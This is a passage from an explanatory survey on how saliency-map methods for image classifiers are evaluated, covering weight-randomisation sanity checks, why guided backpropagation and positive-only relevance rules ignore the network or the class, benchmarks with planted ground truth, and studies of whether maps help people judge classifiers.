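| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, digit remains visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also failed. SmoothGrad's maps changed, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the one for a photograph of a bird came to look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

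The claim that guided backpropagation maps never change when the network is randomised is too strong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report that they confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. But Sixt and colleagues also found that randomising the last layer left the map unchanged, even though that layer determines which class the network chooses.

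The result for gradient times input is mixed because the method multiplies each gradient by its pixel value. Suppose an image has three black background pixels and three white digit pixels, with values (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). On the digit, the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3) and the random network's is (−1, −3, −2). Both maps are zero on the background, whatever the gradients are there. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.81 for absolute values and −0.03 with signs. A viewer would see the same digit in both maps, even though one network has random weights.

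Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input makes the input's structure appear in the map, whatever the network's weights. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text. Sundararajan and Taly argued in reply to the original test that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone looking at a heatmap that shows only absolute values.

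### Edges from an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues used the edge detector as a control. The maps most similar to its output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were the methods least sensitive to randomisation. Multiplying a photograph by its edge map also gave a picture that looked much like these methods' maps.

Even the plain gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single convolutional filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 90, 90, 90, 90, 10, 10, 10, 10 and the random filter has weights (−2, 1, 2), the filter outputs 90 or 10 in the uniform parts, so the ReLUs there are active. At the two positions beside the edge, it outputs −70 and −150, so those ReLUs are inactive.

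A pixel's derivative is the sum of the weights that connect it to active ReLUs. Ignoring the ends of the row, the derivative is 1 in both uniform parts, regardless of brightness. For the four pixels around the edge, it is 3, 2, −2 and −1. The edge is therefore visible in the map even though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they do not prove it.

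### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the class being explained, in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters.

A small example shows why. Suppose each filter covers two pixels, with 1 for bright and −1 for dark. There are four filters, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with two copies of each. The next layer gives one copy of each filter a weight of 1 and the other −1.

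| Rule | Map for patch (1, 1) | Map for patch (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

For the patch (1, −1), only the filters (1, 0) and (0, −1) are active. The plain gradient adds one copy of each and subtracts the other, which gives zero. The deconvnet keeps the positive copies of all four filters, which also cancel out. Guided backpropagation keeps only the active copies with positive weights, which add up to the patch. Explaining another class may change which copies have positive weights, but the ones guided backpropagation keeps still add up to the patch. With real random filters, the cancellation is imperfect, so the plain gradient and the deconvnet give noise instead of zeros.

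This effect requires small filters because the number of filters needed depends on how many pixels each one covers. Guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a cat with 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but gave noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. With max pooling, the deconvnet also recovers the image, because pooling mostly selects active units.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The filters of the first layers respond mainly to edges, so uniform patches disappear and the map looks like a clean drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues tested which layers cause this in VGG-16 by loading trained weights up to a given layer and leaving the rest random. The maps became cleaner as more convolutional layers received trained weights, but loading them into the fully connected layers made almost no difference. Nie and colleagues also altered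 a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in methods that pass relevance only to inputs with positive contributions, such as deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. At each layer, these methods multiply the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column of the matrix adds up to 1 because it shows how one unit divides its relevance among the units below.

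Suppose a network has two pixels and two units in each layer above them, and the matrices, from the pixels upward, are:

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6], B = [0.6 0.2; 0.4 0.8], C = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.7]

The semicolon separates the rows. The first column of AB is 0.6 times the first column of A plus 0.4 times the second column, or (0.58, 0.42). The table shows the two columns of each product. If each class puts all its relevance on one of the top units, these columns are the maps for the classes "cat" and "dog".

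| Product | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference at pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| AB | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.12 |
| ABC | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.06 |

Each new layer mixes the columns of the previous product. A mixture with positive coefficients lies between the columns, so they move closer together. In the limit, all columns are multiples of one another, and the matrix has rank one. The same pattern then reaches the pixels whatever relevance enters at the top. Only the pattern's overall strength can change, and scaling the map for display removes that difference.

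Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices approach rank one under mild conditions, which exclude units that share no inputs. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the columns of [1 −1; 1 1] are perpendicular and stay perpendicular in every power of the matrix.

They tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the methods that collapse, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". They also sent two unrelated random relevance vectors back through each network. The vectors became almost parallel for every modified backward rule except DeepLIFT and the simplest LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these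 networks.

The αβ rule with α = 2, its most common setting, collapsed too, so allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent this. DeepLIFT does not collapse because positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed as well, which strongly supports their explanation.

One common remedy uses the simplest LRP rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, this made the maps respond to randomisation, but the later layers mainly changed how strongly each region appeared, not the details inside it. In ResNet-50, the collapse remained. Contrastive excitation backpropagation changes only the final layer, so Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to stop depending on the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

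Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because photographs in the usual datasets contain one main object. A map that marks this object looks right even if the method would produce the same map for every class.

### Does the task hide the difference?

If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, a correct map for the trained network marks the digit. A correct map for a random network may also mark it, because nothing else in the picture can affect the network's output. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) calls this confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

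One set of experiments used images in which only one of several parts was relevant to the task. The first task paired small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label only from the first group. A ResNet18 trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked both pictures for a network with random weights, but only the espresso for the trained network. In a second task, digits appeared beside a rectangle or a circle, and the map marked whichever object the network had learned to classify.

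Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on training, and a similar map before and after randomisation does not always mean that the method failed. But Yona and Greenfeld compared fully random networks with trained ones. The theory of Nie and colleagues allows the convolutional layers to affect the map, and these layers may have learned to ignore the baboon during training on the pairs. A stricter test would keep the convolutional layers fixed and randomise only the last layer, or compare the maps for two classes whose objects are both in the picture.

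Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish useful methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass it on their tasks.

### What survives when the upper layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the similarity values to rank methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps from guided backpropagation and several LRP variants changed less under randomisation than gradient maps did. Yet those methods did much better than gradient maps in a test that replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred ones.

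This disagreement does not show which test is right. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking in a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Blurring also removes the most from patches with strong edges, so an edge map might do well in the second test without using the network. Several of the researchers also helped develop LRP, but their arguments about the randomisation test don't depend on the deletion result.

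One argument is that noise lowers the similarity. If two windows have the same average, their SSIM is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of first + variance of second + C),

where C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives an SSIM of 0.80, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would get an almost perfect result. The plain gradient may owe part of its good result to its noisiness, since the SSIM can't separate this from a genuine response to the weights.

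The second argument is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Unused pixels stay unused.** If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layer can make it matter. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left a lake and grass mostly blank.
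- **Skip connections preserve the signal.** A ResNet copies activations past some of its layers. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly change.
- **Strong activations tend to remain influential.** If one activation is ten times as large as another and both receive random weights from the same zero-centred normal distribution, the smaller one contributes more only about 6 per cent of the time.

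These reasons explain why maps can stay similar, but they don't fully answer Sixt and colleagues. Asking for a map of "dog" instead of "cat" leaves the trained network intact, and a good map should still distinguish the two animals. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

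Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests in 2024. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the effect of noise by averaging maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The second, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, rather than how similar the maps are, since a map for a random network should be less orderly. Methods no longer gain an advantage from producing maps that are noisy from the start, but the test also no longer shows which layers a map fails to reflect, so a method that depended only on the early layers could still do well.

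### Results from 2025 and 2026

Insensitivity to the weights is still a recognised fault of modified backward rules. Sarpong and Commey list it as the typical failure of these rules and give guided backpropagation as the example. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises earlier theories for describing known failures without predicting new ones. It proposes that the maps from these rules represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. This fits the partial recovery that Nie and colleagues described. However, if a map stays the same when the decision changes, other evidence is needed to show that the network used this information for the decision.

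Papers that introduce new methods now often report a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied cascading randomisation to its own vision transformer, HiT. The maps changed greatly once all the blocks were random. When only the final linear layer was random, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation, so the apparent size of the effect depended on the measure.

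Mask methods also tend to pass. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reported this for its own masks, and Møller and colleagues report it for Ra-NEM, in which a second network produces the map. Such results should be interpreted with care because the second network may use the classifier's internal activations. If it does, and is not retrained after each randomisation, it receives inputs unlike any it was trained on, and its maps may change for that reason alone.

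### What passing and failing mean

If randomising layers changes the network's output but not the map, the map cannot show what those layers contributed, however well it matches the object. It may still be useful for a narrower purpose. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

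Passing the test shows much less than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest methods should meet, and random noise meets it too. A map can also depend on the weights in the wrong way. Grad-CAM passed the original test, but in the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built so that the bottom of the image could not affect the output, it still highlighted that area.

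## Tests with planted evidence and with people

Removal and randomisation tests give only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary network uses. Some researchers get a known answer by building images in which they control where the label information is, then checking that the network relies on it. Others show maps to people and measure whether the maps help them.

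### The pointing game

In the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named class. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre scores 69.5 per cent on the full PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. With GoogLeNet, gradient maps score 79.3 per cent and contrastive excitation backpropagation scores 85.1. On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, pointing at the centre scores 27.7 per cent and the contrastive method scores 53.8.

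Only the map's highest point counts, so the score can depend on how the tester prepares the map. Zhang and colleagues slightly improved the results of the gradient and LRP maps by blurring them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) uses binary masks, which have no single highest point, so it adds up masks of four sizes and blurs the sum before scoring it.

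A more serious flaw is that a bounding box marks the object's location, which may differ from the part of the image the network used. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the map for "father" concentrates on a child. If the network recognises fathers by the children next to them, the map is faithful, but it counts as a miss in the pointing game.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) combines the pointing game with an "alteration game", which checks whether a map highlights the regions that matter to the classifier. A map that scores well in the alteration game but badly in the pointing game suggests that the classifier has learned an effective but unexpected cue.

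### Making a cue necessary

Adding a cue to an image does not guarantee that a network will use it. If every X-ray of a cancer patient has a timestamp, a network can learn the timestamp, the tumour or both. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and counted a map as correct only if it highlighted the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also classify the animals accurately without the backgrounds.

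Their own test removes the alternative:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a new label at random.
2. Alter part of every image with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the other images unchanged.
3. Train a network and use it for the test if its accuracy exceeds 95 per cent.

The birds no longer help predict the label, so a network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. With 200 test images, it would have practically no chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration (watermark, blur, brightness, hue and noise), and 70 of them passed.

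They then measured the share of a map's total absolute value that lay in the region the alteration can affect. For images without a watermark, this is where the watermark would have been, because its absence is evidence for the negative label. The share should be close to 100 per cent, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, where a uniform map would have scored 40 per cent.

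The maps were often better at marking a watermark than at marking its absence. SHAP also did better when the watermark was more visible, although people need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

Expecting 100 per cent may be too strict for some alterations. A network can detect that a region is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings, and then the pixels outside the region matter too. This objection hardly applies to watermarks, which are recognisable on their own.

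Zhou and colleagues also tested networks that could use both sources of information. Suppose each label keeps its original value with probability 0.7. A network can then reach at most 70 per cent accuracy from the birds alone, but 100 per cent from the alteration. The Shapley values divide the gain over guessing, 0.5, as follows:

- Alteration: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.4
- Birds: ½ × [(0.7 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.1

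The altered region should therefore receive at least 80 per cent of the attribution. As the birds became more informative, SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell, as expected, but its attribution to the other alterations did not follow this pattern. The comparison is approximate, because these Shapley values divide a network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides the network's output for one image.

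### The same pictures with different labels

BAM, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), requires knowing only which of two networks relies more on a region, not exactly how important the region is. It contains 100,000 images made by pasting objects of ten classes into ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and the other to name the scene, then checked what each network used by removing the object or the scene.

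| Network trained to name | Full image | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Each network is more accurate than guessing, which would give 10 per cent, so each depends on its own part of the picture. A good method should give the object much higher values for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the pixel and region maps.

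In a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. When only the bamboo forest class contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy for that class from 97 to 78 per cent. When every class contained dogs, accuracy for bamboo forests fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. Grad-CAM gave the dog lower values as its effect on accuracy shrank. The other pixel maps changed much less, and guided backpropagation always showed the dog's outline.

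Zhou and colleagues object that a network could recognise a bamboo forest from the scene alone, so the dog need not receive a high value. The fall of 19 percentage points partly answers this objection because it shows that the network relied on the dog in many of the images, though not all.

Yang and Kim also adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it to a scene left all the class scores almost unchanged. Every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the region much higher values in more than 80 per cent of the images. Yang and Kim count these high values as false positives, but some may be accurate. Their maps keep only positive values, so a dog with contributions of +3 and −3 would look important even though it leaves the score unchanged.

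### Artificial scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses a network that answers questions about computer-generated pictures. Each picture shows 3 to 10 simple shapes on a grey surface. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures and about 140,000 questions, of which 39,761 are about a single object, for example what material a small cyan sphere is made of. For these questions, a good map should mark that object.

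The benchmark uses two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. For example, if a map has the values (5, 3, 1, 1) and the object covers the first and third pixels, the mass accuracy is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. The two highest values are at the first and second pixels, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5. Neither measure requires the map to cover the whole object evenly.

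| Method | Mean mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM and the deconvnet did worst. The ranking partly reflects tuning, because the researchers chose the best settings for each method on the same questions they used to rank the methods. Someone explaining a network in practice has no known answers to use for choosing settings. With a black baseline instead of the average colour, integrated gradients scored only 0.27. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend.

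The evidence that the network relies on the right object is indirect, because the researchers, unlike Yang and Kim, did not remove objects to measure the effect. The network answers 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly, and the plain background contains no clues to the answers. The network can get an object's colour only from the object itself, and restricting the test to colour questions raised the scores of the three best methods by no more than 0.02.

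The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, although Sixt and colleagues found that in deep classifiers this rule produces maps that depend little on the class being explained. The two results may be compatible, because LRP uses the network's activations, which change with the question. The map can therefore change with the question even if it would look much the same for a different answer.

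*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse and colleagues, lets researchers measure what a network relies on instead of inferring it from the task. The dataset has 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. A program draws the birds, so it can redraw them without a given part. The fall in the class score shows how much that part mattered, and a map should give the parts the same relative importance. This test is coarser than scoring individual pixels but closer to how a person would describe a bird.

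*AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and sets the network's weights by hand, so its designers know exactly what the network computes. The paper acknowledges that this setting may seem primitive compared with real images and trained networks. A method that fails there may well fail elsewhere, but success there does not guarantee it will work on photographs.

### Gradients on a block without information

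Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built the BlockMNIST dataset to test plain gradient maps. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is in the top block in half the images.

The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Shah and colleagues checked that they relied on the digit by setting every pixel of the other block to zero. The predictions stayed the same for almost every image, yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

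When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top, the gradient maps marked only the digit. They conclude that a gradient map can mark places where the evidence appears in other images, and call this "feature leakage".

A small classifier shows how a gradient can be large at a position that contributes nothing to the score. Suppose a signal of 1 or −1 appears at one of two positions, and the other position has the value 0. The classifier adds the two values, which always gives the right class. For the image (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), although only the first position contributes to the score. Shah and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can also have equally large gradients at every position where the signal can appear.

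As with the empty street in the "scooter" photograph, the gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, because a signal at the empty position would change the score.

Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes were just as accurate, but their gradient maps marked only the digit. The difference also appeared on photographs, where Shah and colleagues trained new networks on either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest, and compared their accuracy. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative when less than 40 per cent of each image was kept. For the adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative. As in other retraining tests, the new networks may use different information from the original ones.

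### False cues that nobody suspects

Unlike the testers in all these benchmarks, a developer who inspects a real network usually does not know where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted false cue and studied whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who did not know about it.

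The tested methods were ineffective at revealing that a network relied on a planted cue, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also made a network appear to rely on the cue when it did not. These false alarms could lead a developer to waste time correcting a fault that the network does not have.

Inspecting maps has nevertheless uncovered real faults, including reliance on the copyright tag in the horse photographs and on faces and hairstyles in the network that confused doctors with nurses. These cues were visible objects that a person could name once the map highlighted them. Blur has no distinct outline, so a map that marks the background does not show whether the network uses the blur, the colour or the grass.

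People can overlook even visible cues. The researchers who found the copyright tag didn't notice that another network used padding to recognise aeroplanes until SpRAy grouped the maps. Readers also can't judge how reliable inspection is from published successes, because these don't include the number of false cues that people missed.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before inspecting the real network. Developers train another network that must use a known cue, then check whether their chosen method marks that cue. This shows whether the method can find that kind of cue, but developers can only test for the kinds they think of.

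### What people learn from maps

A map can increase someone's trust in a classifier without helping them judge it, so the clearest studies give people tasks that have a correct answer.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay people and 11 experts decide whether a classifier's labels were correct. On ImageNet photographs, seeing maps helped people no more than seeing similar images from the training set. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw maps did worse than the classifier alone. The usual automatic scores for maps were poor predictors of how well people did with the maps.

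*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used studies with nearly 1,000 participants to test Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable. It measured people's trust in predictions separately from their ability to judge whether the predictions were correct. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

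In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's labels. The 1,150 participants studied examples with maps and then guessed which label the classifier would give to new images. The maps helped people recognise the bias of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, but none of the methods helped them predict a classifier's errors on ImageNet. One simple rule about the background explains many predictions in the husky task, whereas ImageNet errors may have many causes, which would make it harder to learn a rule from a few maps.

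In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed gradient maps from three versions of a network. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the label. A cleaner map could get higher ratings on both scales without being more faithful.

Participants in the *MorphoSHAP* (2026) study see a heatmap beside a masked photograph and name the object. Each person sees five maps from each of four methods, and no method gains an advantage by revealing more of the image than the others. The task has a right answer, but it tests whether a person can recognise the object from the visible region, and the classifier may have used something else in that region.

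In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries saw maps for photographs with at least two objects and tried to work out which target each map was made for. This tests whether a map depends on the class, and maps from positive-only rules often do not. However, a map that makes its class easy to guess can still mislead people.

*Don't be fooled*, by Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, shows that methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM can make the class being explained seem more likely than it is. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. A map for "dog" may mark only the dog, so someone who sees just that map could think the classifier favours "dog". This could help explain why people in *HIVE* trusted wrong predictions.

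### Comparing maps with human attention

A map that matches where people look is evidence that the classifier and people use similar strategies only if the map is also faithful to the classifier. The human data also need to match the task, because people look at different things when naming an object than when viewing a picture freely.

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people blurred pictures and let them sharpen the areas they needed to answer a question. They compared these areas with the attention maps of question-answering networks. The rank correlation was at most about 0.26, compared with 0.62 between different people. A saliency model that did not use the question reached about 0.50, probably helped by people's tendency to look near the centre. A map can therefore resemble human attention without depending on the question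 or the network.

In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of seven artworks that they considered relevant to a term such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven maps by how well each matched their marks. The ranking measures plausibility by design, since participants judged the maps against their own marks.

*Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2024) describes FovEx, an explanation method based on human vision. FovEx shows the network an image that is sharp around one point and blurred elsewhere, as a human eye would see it. It uses gradients to move this point to where the network can recognise the class better, and repeats this several times. The final map is a weighted sum of smooth spots around the points it visited.

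The table gives normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) scores, which compare maps with the gaze of people who viewed photographs freely. It also gives deletion and insertion scores for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | NSS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.72 | 0.240 | 0.840 |
| RISE | 0.63 | 0.158 | 0.782 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.674 |
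| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.157 | 0.818 |
| Class embedding projection | 0.12 | 0.155 | 0.817 |

FovEx matched human gaze best but had the worst deletion score of all the methods except a random control. Class embedding projection, a method for transformers, had the best deletion score and one of the weakest matches with gaze. FovEx had the best insertion score, but that score tends to favour spread-out maps like its own. The results therefore don't settle how faithful FovEx is, but they show that a method can match gaze better and still score worse on a test of faithfulness. Gaze during free viewing is also a poor guide to how people classify objects, since the observers did not have to name anything.

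Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used a more suitable comparison in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. Their human maps record which parts of an image help people recognise the object. Across 84 networks trained on ImageNet, they found a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people. They then trained networks to match the human maps as well as the labels, which improved both agreement and accuracy.

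Agreement between human importance maps and a network's gradient maps can be read as a sign of similar strategies, but this depends on how well gradient maps represent the network's strategy. Experiments on BlockMNIST show that such maps can mark areas the network does not use in a given image. Agreement is also weaker evidence when a network has been trained to produce human-like gradients, because the gradient of a class score can change while every prediction stays the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed. Covering the parts of an image that people rely on and comparing how much the performance of people and networks drops would test the similarity without relying on gradient maps.
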